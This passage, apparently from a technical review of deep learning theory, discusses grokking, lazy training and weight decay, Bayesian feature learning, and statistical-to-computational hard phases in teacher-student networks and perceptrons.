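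The map supports the claim that generalising solutions are preferred, because they fill more of the weight space at equal training loss. However, it shows no sign that memorising networks are in a metastable phase. Zhang and colleagues liken these networks to a glass, the rapid fall in training loss to fast cooling, and generalisation to slow relaxation towards equilibrium. When they held the total size of the weights at 30, the AdamW run stayed close to the highest-entropy path and the delay largely disappeared. An optimiser they built on the sampling method also generalised with almost no delay, even though the weights grew to a size of about 175, so a network can generalise without small weights.

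Zhang and colleagues say that their results overturn the first-order transition reported by Rubin and colleagues, and suggest that differences in architecture and data explain the disagreement. The studies also differ in loss function and in whether the network was at equilibrium. Rubin and colleagues studied two-layer networks at equilibrium, with squared error, added noise and effectively complete data. Zhang and colleagues studied a transformer far from equilibrium during training, with cross-entropy loss and half the data.

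The two groups also used different order parameters. Zhang and colleagues argue that a first-order transition would make test accuracy jump. In the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe, single units jump between minima while the output of the whole network changes smoothly, so a continuous accuracy curve doesn't rule out this kind of transition.

The map could also hide a barrier. Each point gives the total volume of all networks with the same loss and accuracy, wherever they lie in weight space. If barriers surround the memorising networks that AdamW finds, but other networks with the same loss and accuracy have an open route to generalising, the total would show no dip even though AdamW was stuck. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) makes the related point that the entropy analysis establishes that generalising solutions are accessible but does not characterise the dynamics.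 The map also leaves out weight decay, which Zhang and colleagues used in the AdamW runs that grokked and which Varma and colleagues consider the main source of the preference.

### Barrier, glass or slow drift

A network could also generalise late because it moves steadily but slowly downhill, which requires neither a barrier nor a glass. These three explanations make different predictions.

| | Barrier | Glass | Slow drift |
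|---|---|---|---|
| Training without noise | Never generalises | Freezes before it generalises | Generalises after a similar delay |
| Delays across repeated runs | As spread out as their mean | Vary widely | Similar |
| Progress during the plateau | None until a sudden exit | Slows as the plateau lasts | Continues, even if test accuracy hides it |
| Slower fitting of the training data | No change if the network still enters the trap | Shorter delay | Little change |

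The strongest evidence against a barrier is that networks grok without batch noise, as Varma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found when computing each step from the whole training set. Large steps can make AdamW unstable, which also creates fluctuations, but Varma and colleagues report no such instability in most of their runs. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks do have a barrier, but it comes from weight decay holding unlearned patterns at zero, not from memorisation.

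The lack of noise also counts against a literal glass, since a glass needs heat to relax. Zhang and colleagues propose that gradients become very small once the training loss is low, which would amount to slow drift.

Networks also make progress during the plateau. In the run with a delay of thousands of steps, the trigonometric algorithm's contribution to the output was already growing between steps 200 and 1,500, while the weights shrank. The timing is also consistent with this. With the settings used, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step if nothing opposes it, which halves the weights in about 700 steps. The plateau from step 200 to step 3,500 is therefore long enough for nearly five halvings.

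The simulation that Varma and colleagues built to illustrate their theory shows that drift is enough. It combines two fixed lookup tables, one that generalises and one that memorises, with adjustable strengths w_G and w_M. Only the sum of the strengths affects the training loss. The weight penalty is proportional to

P_G²·w_G^(2/κ) + P_M²·w_M^(2/κ)

where P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights that each table needs at full strength, and κ plays the role of the network's depth. If κ is below 2, this penalty is convex and the loss has a single minimum, which mixes the two tables. If κ is above 2, w_G = 0 is always a local minimum, for the same reason that zero output trapped the three-layer linear network. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, so its only minimum has w_G eight times as large as w_M. It still produced grokking, because w_G started out growing very slowly.

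Weight decay can't always determine how long grokking takes. With the learning rate and weight decay of Cullen and colleagues, shrinkage from weight decay alone would take about 700 million steps to halve the weights. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is itself biased towards efficient solutions. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) quotes a fit in which the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate to the power 0.50 times the weight decay to the power 0.64. Simple shrinkage would give a power of 1 for both. An Arrhenius law would usually make the delay far more sensitive to the learning rate, but the fit assumed a power law and left about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

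Drift fits the results worst when the training set is only slightly larger than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, and at least six ended at a middling test accuracy. Others stayed there for millions of steps before they generalised. In one hand-picked run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for 10 million more. Then the size of the weights dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%.

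Simple shrinkage, at 700 steps per halving, is far too fast to explain a plateau of 10 million steps. Varma and colleagues speculate that the network eventually found a more efficient version of the generalising algorithm. The plateau could be a metastable phase, in which case the wait would be longest near the critical size if the barrier grows as the preference weakens, as it does in nucleation. It could also be a saddle that the network had approached very closely. Repeating such a run from the middle of its plateau with different amounts of added noise would help distinguish these explanations, because noise shortens the wait exponentially at a barrier but only slightly at a saddle.

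## Why can large initial weights keep a network from learning features?

A network with large initial weights can fit its training data while barely changing those weights. Its hidden layers then keep the features from their random initialisation, which researchers call lazy training. A lazy network may generalise poorly, but its training loss is already near zero, so almost nothing pushes it towards a better solution. This may be one cause of the slow drift that explained delayed generalisation better than a barrier did.

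### Why a large scale freezes the features

Take a model h(w) whose output is zero at the starting weights w₀, and multiply that output by a constant α, so that the prediction is α·h(w). To reach a target y, h only has to change by y/α. Write g for the gradient of h at w₀. A small move Δw changes h by g·Δw, so the shortest move that fits the target has length

|Δw| ≈ |y| / (α|g|)

The gradient also changes along the way, by about C·|Δw|, where C is the curvature of h. As a fraction of the gradient's own size, the change is

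C·|Δw| / |g| ≈ C·|y| / (α|g|²)

Both quantities fall as 1/α. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach derived this criterion for squared error in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). They divided the loss by α² so that training runs at a comparable speed for every α. They also proved that, over any fixed training time, the weights stay within order 1/α of their starting values and the predictions stay within order 1/α of those of the linearised model, in which the gradient never changes.

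The gradients determine how learning one example affects the others. The tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), measures how much correcting the prediction f at x′ also changes the prediction at x. If the gradients don't change during training, K doesn't either, and training is kernel regression, which fits the data using fixed features.

### A model with two weights

Suppose the model f = ab is trained toward a target of 1 with loss ½(1 − ab)², starting from b = 0, where its output is zero. The kernel is a² + b². Gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the initial value of a determines where each run ends.

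| | Start at a = 0.1 | Start at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach half the target | 3.0 | 0.007 |
| Final a and b | 1.00 and 1.00 | 10.0005 and 0.1 |
| Kernel before and after | 0.01 and 2.00 | 100 and 100.02 |

From the large start, the weights move by about 1% of their initial length. This agrees with the 1/α rule, because multiplying both weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100, which has the same effect as setting α = 100. From the small start, the weights move by 13 times their initial length and the kernel grows 200-fold. Training is also about 400 times faster from the large start, so the lazy solution is like the product that forms first in a chemical reaction.

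Both runs end with the same function here, since f has only one output to match. The runs can differ if f has a second pair of weights, so that f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and the only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with target 1. If both a's start at 10, the slopes a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ end at 0.80 and 0.40. If both a's start at 0.1, the slopes end at 0.98 and 0.05. Both runs fit the example, but on the new input (0, 1), where the right answer is 0, the lazy run, which started at 10, predicts 0.40 and the other predicts 0.05.

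In the lazy run, each slope grows in proportion to its input. In the other run, each weight's gradient depends on the other weight in its pair, so once a pair becomes larger than the others, it also grows faster and comes to dominate the fit.

Chizat and colleagues found the same effect in networks. They trained a two-layer network on data from a teacher network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. The test loss rose with the variance of the initial weights until it matched that of the linearised model. They also trained a widened version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with the output scaled by 10⁷. However, the scaled network reached only 61.0% on its training images, so it had failed to fit the data rather than fitting it lazily and generalising badly.

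### Width and parametrisation

A network can also become lazy by becoming wide. Suppose a two-layer network's output is a constant c times the sum of the contributions from m hidden units. If each contribution changes by δ in a useful direction, the output changes by c·m·δ, so fitting a target of fixed size requires a δ of about 1/(cm). With c = 1/√m, each contribution changes by about 1/√m, or 1% of its size at 10,000 units. With c = 1/m, each contribution has to change by a fixed amount however wide the network is.

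The usual initialization corresponds to a scale of 1/√m. Chizat and colleagues note that this scale is practically unavoidable for very wide networks with more than two layers if the weights are independent, because other scales make the initial gradients explode or vanish. In their two-layer experiments, test error grew with width under 1/√m and stayed fairly close to zero under 1/m.

The 1/m scaling gives the mean-field limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that networks learn features in this limit and under μP, a set of rules that adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width of each layer. So width alone doesn't make a network lazy. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the regime of an infinitely wide network to the relationship between initialisation scale, learning rate and width.

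### A trap without a barrier

Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss, and the curve connects a = 10 to a = b = 1. The lazy run stops at a = 10 because the loss has no slope along the curve. There is no barrier for noise to carry it over, so a very small extra force is enough to move it.

Weight decay supplies such a force. If the penalty is β/2 times the sum of the squared weights, a² − b² shrinks as e^(−2βt) regardless of the data. It falls from 100 to 1 in ln(10)/β time units, which is 2,300 for β = 0.001. Reaching half the target takes only 0.007. In the model with two pairs, weight decay favours the solution with the smallest total slope. The total is 1.2 for the lazy solution and 1 for the true rule, (1, 0), so the drift leads to the true rule.

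Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a large class of networks behaves similarly, namely smooth networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of s when all weights are multiplied by s. If the initial weights are A times a fixed start, the network makes the same predictions as the kernel method until just before time (1/β)·log A. Soon after, it comes close to a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data. As A grows, the switch takes a vanishing fraction of the total time, which explains why generalisation can look sudden even though the weights shrink steadily.

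Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, removed the requirement that the initial weights be large. They proved that, as the weight decay β goes to zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay to a set of solutions with the same loss. At a time of about 1/β, it starts to drift within that set towards smaller weights. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, the path stays bounded, and every solution in the set is a local minimum.

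In one of their tests, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 (a table built from three patterns) using half its entries. With β = 0.001, the training loss reached zero quickly, and the model's table contained many large patterns. All but three of these patterns began to shrink at a time of about 100, and by about 10,000 the model had recovered the true table.

The drift can also get trapped, because it stops at any local minimum of weight size within the set. The absence of a barrier also depends on the network having enough weights to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues proved that lazy training of a network with too few weights converges to a local minimum that is generally not the best one, and the network is stuck there.

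Without weight decay, the drift depends on the remaining gradient. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and the network eventually leaves the lazy regime. Lyu and colleagues report that networks trained this way on modular addition eventually generalise perfectly, but without a sharp transition. Squared error can reach exactly zero, which stops the drift, and Boursier and colleagues know of no case of regression showing grokking without weight decay.

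However, two earlier studies report such cases. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, and *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports one in a network that predicts a property of molecules. In the first study's runs, the training loss was low but not zero when the features began to change, so the remaining error could still change the weights. The claim probably holds only for networks that fit their data exactly.

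Noise can also cause drift along a set of solutions, but only if it persists when the loss is zero. With squared error, batch noise disappears at zero loss, but noise from random errors added to the labels does not.

### Does the initial scale control the delay?

Liu and colleagues varied the scale of a student network's initial weights. The student learned from 100 examples generated by a teacher network of the same shape, with five inputs, five outputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. Students whose initial weights were half the standard size generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. Students whose initial weights were twice the standard size never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalised quickly with a weight decay of 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on weight decay, but the time to reach 95%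 test accuracy was inversely proportional to it, as expected if weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially.

They then produced delays in generalisation on ordinary tasks by using large initial weights and very little data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. On film reviews, a network with six times the standard initial weights fitted its 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at about step 1,000. The same network with standard initial weights showed no delay. The effect was weaker than on arithmetic. These settings are unusual, so the experiments show that lazy trapping can happen outside arithmetic, but not that it is common.

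Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs and computing each gradient from the whole training set. Training accuracy reached 100% by a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million. Initial weights up to 100 times larger and weaker weight decay both lengthened the delay. In a second test, a model had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted them in about 10 steps and generalised after about a million. For this second test, the formula (1/β)·log A gives about 230,000 steps, which is within a factor of about four of the observed time, although the theorem describes the limit of large A and they used A = 10.

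These experiments all changed the size of the weights, so they can't separate two explanations for delayed generalisation. Liu and colleagues proposed that good solutions lie in a shell of moderate weight size, and that a network generalises when weight decay brings it into that shell. Lyu and colleagues object that many networks can represent the same classifiers at every weight size, so why such a shell would exist needs explaining. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to laziness, which large weights cause, as do other changes.

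Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing only the output scale. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the delay before generalisation disappeared when the output scale was small enough, with weight decay and the AdamW optimiser unchanged. The same happened on MNIST in a network that started with large weights. They also found grokking in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Its weights grew during training, so a theory based on shrinking weights can't explain the result. *Deep Grokking* (2024) reports that two networks trained on different amounts of data had largely overlapping weight sizes throughout training, even though they generalised differently. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal role of weight size unclear.

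The evidence favours laziness over weight size as the direct cause of these delays. They also require an initial kernel that is poorly suited to the task and enough data to learn the features. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with targets made from the eigenvectors of the initial kernel, which rank patterns by how easily the kernel learns them. Training and test loss fell together for the easiest pattern. Test loss fell late for the 70th pattern and never fell for the 100th.

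*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) identifies the ratio of initial weights to targets as the controlling quantity, so smaller initial weights, larger targets or a smaller output scale should all shorten the delay. None of the experiments above used a large language model. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) links whether transformers reason or memorise to their initialisation, in tasks that require combining several operations.

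### The cost of starting too small

Small initial weights avoid lazy training, but they place the network near the saddle at zero output. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the network takes to escape when the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary scale. The escape time does not depend on ε if r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. The total depth affects only the constants.

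For two and three small layers, this agrees with the escape times calculated earlier for linear networks. With ε = 0.001, four small layers would multiply the wait by about a million, ignoring constants. Making only one or two layers small can keep the wait short. The result requires the target to have some linear correlation with the input, and it covers only the first escape. The time to escape lazy training under weight decay grows only with the logarithm of the initial scale, but it also includes a factor of 1/β, which is often 1,000 or more.

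### Is lazy training a failure by Bayesian standards?

In at least one case, lazy training does not miss features that the posterior would have learned. In a network with standard scaling and infinite width, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The posterior is then also a kernel method, and its kernel is the covariance of those outputs. This kernel generally differs from the tangent kernel that governs lazy training, so the two predictions can differ somewhat, but neither method learns features.

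In the model with two slopes, each slope can be written as (1/√m)·Σ ab, summed over m pairs of weights, with a standard normal prior on every weight. The product of one pair is usually near zero and occasionally large, so with m = 1 the prior favours solutions in which one slope is large and the other is near zero. As m grows, the sum becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and this preference disappears. For the training example (1, 0.5) with target 1, the posterior mean in the limit of large m is (0.80, 0.40), the same solution reached in the lazy run.

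If 1/m replaces 1/√m, the probability among wide networks that fit the example exactly concentrates instead on slopes of about (0.84, 0.31). With a target of 10, it concentrates on about (9.7, 0.6), so the first slope produces nearly all of the output. With 1/√m, the slopes for that target are (8, 4), the same ratio as for the original target. So the posterior does learn features in the mean-field limit, and more strongly when the target is large compared with the typical output under the prior.

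Feature learning also depends on the sample size. With 1/m scaling, the prior's penalty on any nonzero slope grows in proportion to m, so at the ordinary temperature the number of examples must grow with the width before the posterior moves away from zero at all. With 1/√m scaling and finite width, the corrections to the Gaussian process should become large when the number of examples n is comparable to the width. This rough estimate assumes that the kernel suits the task badly, so that the penalty for fitting with fixed features grows in proportion to n. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reviews a calculation of this kind for two-layer convolutional networks, in which feature learning shifts the target that the kernel method has to fit.

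Rubin and colleagues sampled finite networks at equilibrium and found that they learned the cubic part of their target from far fewer examples than an infinitely wide network would need. A lazy training run on that problem would have missed features that the posterior has.

The number of training examples must also fall in a middle range. Kumar and colleagues studied a target that depends on the square of the input along one hidden direction among D. A kernel method needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target. In principle, about D examples are enough to determine the direction, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, although an efficient algorithm can need more. Between D and D² examples, a posterior that can learn features should predict much better than a lazy network. With far fewer than D, neither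 can find the direction, and with far more than D², the lazy network also succeeds.

The LLC comparison in the previous section applies to a fixed network as n grows, while the Gaussian process limit applies to a fixed n as the width grows. They can therefore favour different solutions without contradicting each other.

When the posterior favours features, it does so partly because of the prior, and the prior can be wrong. Lyu and colleagues built a case in which the data suited the kernel solution. They drew 32 training points from two classes separated by a wide gap along a direction that involved many inputs. Test accuracy reached 100% early, then fell to nearly 50% as weight decay moved the network towards a solution with smaller weights. They call this misgrokking. In that experiment, the network would have predicted better if it had stayed in the lazy regime.

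## When can no known efficient method reach the Bayes-optimal solution?

Shrinking a lazy network's initial weights or adding weight decay can usually free it. For some learning problems, nobody knows a comparable remedy. In these problems, the data determine a much better solution and the posterior favours it, but every fast algorithm researchers have tried stops at a worse one. A range of sample sizes where this happens is called a hard phase. The clearest cases are problems where researchers can calculate how well the posterior does.

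### The best possible error

As in the teacher-student experiments described earlier, a teacher network with random weights labels random inputs for a student of the same shape. The student's prior is the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from, and its likelihood has the correct amount of label noise. A student that predicts with the average output over its posterior is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other method with the same data has a lower expected squared error.

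The Bayes-optimal error is a lower bound on the average error of any algorithm, however long it runs. Given the data and a new input, the teacher's output has some posterior mean m and variance v. A method that predicts ŷ therefore has an expected squared error of v + (ŷ − m)², which is smallest at ŷ = m. The bound is an average over teachers, so a method built around one particular teacher could beat it on that teacher. The bound also depends on the prior being correct.

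A single sample from the posterior has twice the expected squared error of the posterior average. Given the data, the teacher's weights are distributed like a posterior sample, so the expected squared difference between the teacher's output and that of an independent sample is 2v, where v is the posterior variance of the output. A trained network has only one setting of its weights, so 2v is a fairer benchmark for it than v.

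### A free energy with two valleys

The classic example is a perceptron with N weights, each +1 or −1, that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Györgyi in 1990, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby in 1992, analysed how a student learns to match such a teacher from αN noiseless examples. Every student that fits all the examples is equally probable under the posterior.

Let R be the overlap between student and teacher, so that a fraction (1 + R)/2 of their weights agree. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N·H(R)), where

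H(R) = −((1+R)/2)·log((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2)·log((1−R)/2)

For Gaussian inputs, such a student gives the wrong label with probability arccos(R)/π, the angle between the two weight vectors divided by π. Averaged over data sets, the number of students that fit everything is therefore e^(−N·φ(R)), with a free energy per weight of

φ(R) = −H(R) − α·log(1 − arccos(R)/π)

The teacher, at R = 1, always has φ = 0 and is a narrow local minimum of φ at every α. If a student differs from the teacher in a small fraction ε of its weights, the first term lowers φ by about ε·log(1/ε), but the second raises it by about 2α√ε/π, which is larger when ε is small enough. The table shows what happens further from the teacher.

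| Examples per weight (α) | Valley away from the teacher | Ridge between valley and teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.081, at overlap 0.59 | 0.024, at overlap 0.99 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.041, at overlap 0.77 | 0.054, at overlap 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.8 | none | none | 0 |

At α = 1.2, the valley has lower free energy than the teacher, so with 1,000 weights about e⁸¹ other students fit the data as well as the teacher. At α = 1.6, the teacher has the lowest free energy and the posterior has switched to perfect recovery, but the valley remains, and students in it mislabel about 22% of new inputs. At α = 1.8, the free energy decreases all the way to the teacher.

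This formula puts the switch at α = 1.45 and the disappearance of the valley at α = 1.73. Both figures are too high because a few unusual data sets with very many solutions inflate the average. For typical data sets, *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) gives about 1.245 for the switch and 1.49 for the disappearance of the valley. The formula behind the 1.245 value has been proved for this kind of model. The switch is the information-theoretic threshold, above which the data determine the teacher, and the valley disappears at the spinodal. The hard phase lies between these two values.

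Above 1.245, a typical data set has no exact solution other than the teacher, so the exact posterior has no mass in the valley. The valley still affects any search that passes through imperfect students, because students with a few errors are far more numerous there than near the teacher.

The best-studied fast method is approximate message passing (AMP). It keeps an estimate between −1 and +1 for each weight and repeatedly updates every estimate using all the examples. For large N, its progress follows the free energy curve downhill from an overlap near zero, so it stops in the valley. Benedetti and colleagues report that it recovers the whole teacher only above 1.49. Exhaustive search would work from 1.245, but with 1,000 weights it would have to check about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

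Finding any student that fits all the examples, whether or not it is the teacher, becomes difficult even earlier. Exponentially many solutions exist below 1.245, but Benedetti and colleagues estimate that the arrangement of these solutions starts to obstruct a broad class of algorithms at about 1.15. Their estimate relies on an approximation they know to be inexact.

The hard phase can also be much wider. Benedetti and colleagues replaced the sign function with a square wave, so the output flips each time the weighted sum moves by δ. As δ shrinks, the information-theoretic threshold falls to one example per weight, the lowest possible value because each label carries at most one bit and each weight contains one. Meanwhile, the number of examples message passing needs for recovery grows without limit.

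### Wide networks that do not specialise

The perceptron has a single unit, whereas *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher with d inputs and k hidden units. As d grows, k grows in proportion to d and the number of examples n in proportion to d², so n is comparable to the number of weights. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus noise, and the student is given the weights of this sum (the readout weights).

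The activation function of the hidden units has linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The linear part of the teacher depends on only d numbers, which the student learns almost perfectly. The quadratic part depends on a d × d matrix that combines the weights of all the units, and d² examples are enough to learn it at least partly. The cubic part has about d³ coefficients, far more than the number of examples, so the student can learn it only by finding the kd weights of the teacher's individual units. Until it does, the higher-order parts act as extra noise.

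A student has specialised when its units align with individual units of the teacher. Before that, it is in what Barbier and colleagues call the universal phase, where the error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights. In an earlier paper, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), the same group locates the transition by comparing the free energies of the two solutions and finds that it is discontinuous. With ReLU units, k = d/2 and very little noise, the posterior specialises at n = 0.22d² if all readout weights are equal, 0.12d² if their signs are random, and 0.02d² if they are Gaussian.

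Unequal readout weights turn the single transition into a sequence of transitions. A unit with a larger readout weight affects the output more, so the student learns it from fewer examples. With Gaussian readout weights, the theory predicts infinitely many transitions.

Barbier and colleagues then tested whether algorithms find the specialised solution. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves, on networks with 150 inputs and 75 ReLU units. With equal readout weights, runs started at the teacher's weights stayed specialised, while those started from random weights stayed at the error of the universal phase. With tanh units, both reached the specialised solution.

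For weights of ±1, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects each one, found the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher. From random weights it became stuck in a glassy state, and for some sample sizes its error was higher than that of the universal phase. A modified message-passing algorithm, which by construction cannot specialise, still reached the universal error at those sizes, so the sampler did worse than a known fast method.

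To measure how the delay grows with d, they trained ReLU students of various sizes with the Adam optimiser on 5d² examples, more than 20 times the number at which the posterior specialises. The best possible error, not counting label noise, was about 0.00001, compared with 0.012 in the universal phase. For each d they tried many batch sizes and kept the fastest. They counted the updates until the test error fell below the universal value, and fitted both an exponential and a power law in d to the counts. They did the same with HMC, using a different activation function and d² examples. The table gives the misfit (χ²) of each curve across three choices of error or overlap threshold. A lower χ² means a better fit.

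| Readout weights | Adam, exponential | Adam, power law | HMC, exponential | HMC, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6 to 21 | 27 to 61 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| Random signs | 4.5 to 13 | 12 to 17 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 7.7 to 8.6 |
| Gaussian | 0.8 to 3.0 | 0.6 to 2.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

For the first two kinds of readout weights, the exponential fits better at every threshold. For Gaussian readout weights, neither curve fits clearly better, and Barbier and colleagues call the evidence for hardness inconclusive. That case may be easier because the student can start by learning the units with large readout weights, though the experiments don't establish this. A better fit than one power law doesn't prove exponential growth, particularly when the exponential's misfit is as high as 21.

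The plateaus are stronger evidence of trapping in a particular phase. With equal readout weights or random signs, Adam's test error stayed for a long time at about twice the universal Bayes error, and the plateau lengthened as d grew. The theory predicts twice the Bayes error for a single posterior sample from the metastable universal phase, although Adam does not sample from a posterior.

Barbier and colleagues do not expect their formulas to be exact. The derivation assumes that the outputs of posterior samples are jointly Gaussian, which they check only numerically. For purely quadratic units with Gaussian weights, the formulas can wrongly predict specialisation, although the free energy is off by less than 1%. Giving the student the readout weights does not change the posterior at leading order, but it could change how training proceeds.

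The same group extends the theory to several hidden layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025). As the number of examples grows, the layers nearest the input specialise first and deeper ones follow. Deeper teachers also take more data to learn. In experiments with one and two hidden layers, whether algorithms reached the optimal error depended on the teacher, particularly on whether its readout weights were discrete. The theory describes only trained networks, so it doesn't predict the order in which layers learn during training.

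This work also connects hardness to lazy training. The message-passing algorithm that matches the universal phase predicts about as well as an optimally tuned kernel method. A network can therefore change its weights substantially and still predict no better than a method with fixed features.

### Noise that slows algorithms more than the posterior

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, consider a teacher with a single weight vector w and labels

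y = √λ·σ(w·x) + ξ

where σ is an even function, ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a small λ means that the labels are mostly noise. The goal is an estimate of w that is better than a random guess. Write z for w·x. Since σ is even, labels carry no information about the sign of z, so message passing has to pick up w from a correlation between some function of the label and z² − 1. The noise sensitivity exponent β* is the smallest whole number β for which the average of σ(z)^β·(z² − 1) over a standard Gaussian z is not zero.

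For σ(z) = z² − 1, the exponent is 1. For σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the average is zero at β = 1 and positive at β = 2, so the exponent is 2. Defilippis and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to zero, the posterior needs a number of examples per weight proportional to 1/λ, whatever the exponent. The best message-passing algorithm needs a number proportional to 1/λ^β*, where β* is the exponent.

The exponent is 2 because the label is uncorrelated with z² − 1 and only its square is correlated with it, and squaring a noisy label makes a weak signal much weaker. For the quartic function, scaled to have variance 1, the posterior requires about 2/λ examples per weight to leading order, and message passing requires about 1/(32λ²). At λ = 0.0001, the posterior requires about 20,000 examples per weight and message passing about 3 million.

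The same exponent applies to teachers that sum p hidden units without label noise. When a student learns one unit, the other units act as noise, with λ = 1/p. For even activation functions, Defilippis and colleagues prove that message passing needs on the order of p^β* examples per input to tell the units apart. A calculation that is not fully rigorous shows that the posterior needs only about p examples per input.

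The exponent seems to conflict with the experiments on wide networks. It is 1 for ReLU and 2 for tanh, so ReLU should be easy and tanh hard, but HMC found the specialised solution for tanh and missed it for ReLU. Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of specialisation. Defilippis and colleagues count a student as specialised once it has learned anything that distinguishes the units from one another, whereas Barbier and colleagues require units to match one by one. The quadratic matrix learned in the universal phase could be enough to meet the first definition. For tanh, the conflict may come from the size of the network. The theory takes the number of inputs to infinity before the number of units, and a network with 150 inputs and 75 units is far from that limit.

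The proofs also assume Gaussian inputs and random teacher weights. Defilippis and colleagues expect the scaling to hold for many other input distributions, but have not shown it.

### What the word "hard" rests on

No one has proved that all fast algorithms must fail in these hard phases. A proof would be at least as difficult as resolving some of the central open questions of computer science, so the evidence is that large classes of algorithms fail.

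The first kind of evidence is the failure of message passing. Theorems show that message passing is optimal among first-order iterative methods, which use the data only through repeated matrix multiplications and simple functions of the results. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists among its open questions whether it is also the best of all efficient algorithms. If a better efficient algorithm existed, the spinodal would mark only the limit of message passing.

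A second line of evidence uses the geometry of solutions. A problem has the overlap gap property if, for some number m and some interval of overlaps, no m solutions exist whose pairwise overlaps all lie in that interval. This rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. For pairs of solutions, the proof replaces the examples one at a time until the whole data set is new. The overlap between the algorithm's first output and its current output starts at 1 and ends low. Because the output changes only slightly at each step, this overlap must at some point fall inside the forbidden interval, which is a contradiction. This proof requires the gap to hold for solutions of different data sets along the way, which is usually true at the same threshold.

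Message passing, Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added Gaussian noise) and low-degree polynomials are all stable in many such problems. In the square-wave perceptron, the gap appears at fewer examples per weight as δ shrinks. However, Benedetti and colleagues note that isolated solutions do not by themselves make a problem hard. Typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated at any number of examples, but when there are few examples, algorithms succeed by finding atypical solutions in dense clusters.

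An overlap gap can also appear in an easy problem. In planted clique, the task is to find a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network. Maleki and colleagues report that the natural cost function still has the gap at clique sizes where efficient methods work. A modified cost function is easy to optimise and leads to the hidden group. A gap therefore rules out some ways of searching the landscape of one cost function, but another cost function for the same problem may have no such obstacle.

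The third line of evidence comes from studying algorithms with limited access to the data. A statistical-query algorithm can only request the average of some function over the data, never individual examples, and the answers contain errors about as large as sampling noise. Gradient descent on large batches works in roughly this way, since a gradient is a list of averages.

Sparse parity is the standard hard case. The label is determined by whether k secret bits out of d contain an odd number of ones, as in the odd-or-even task that Dong used to study circuits. Different sets of k bits give uncorrelated labels, so by Parseval's identity, a query whose answer is accurate to ±τ can rule out at most 1/τ² candidate sets. With 10,000 examples, τ is about 0.01, so each query rules out at most 10,000 candidates. For k = 10 and d = 100, there are about 17 trillion candidates, and an algorithm that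 relies on such queries may need about 1.7 billion of them. In principle, about 44 examples contain enough information to identify the set, since 2⁴⁴ is about 17 trillion.

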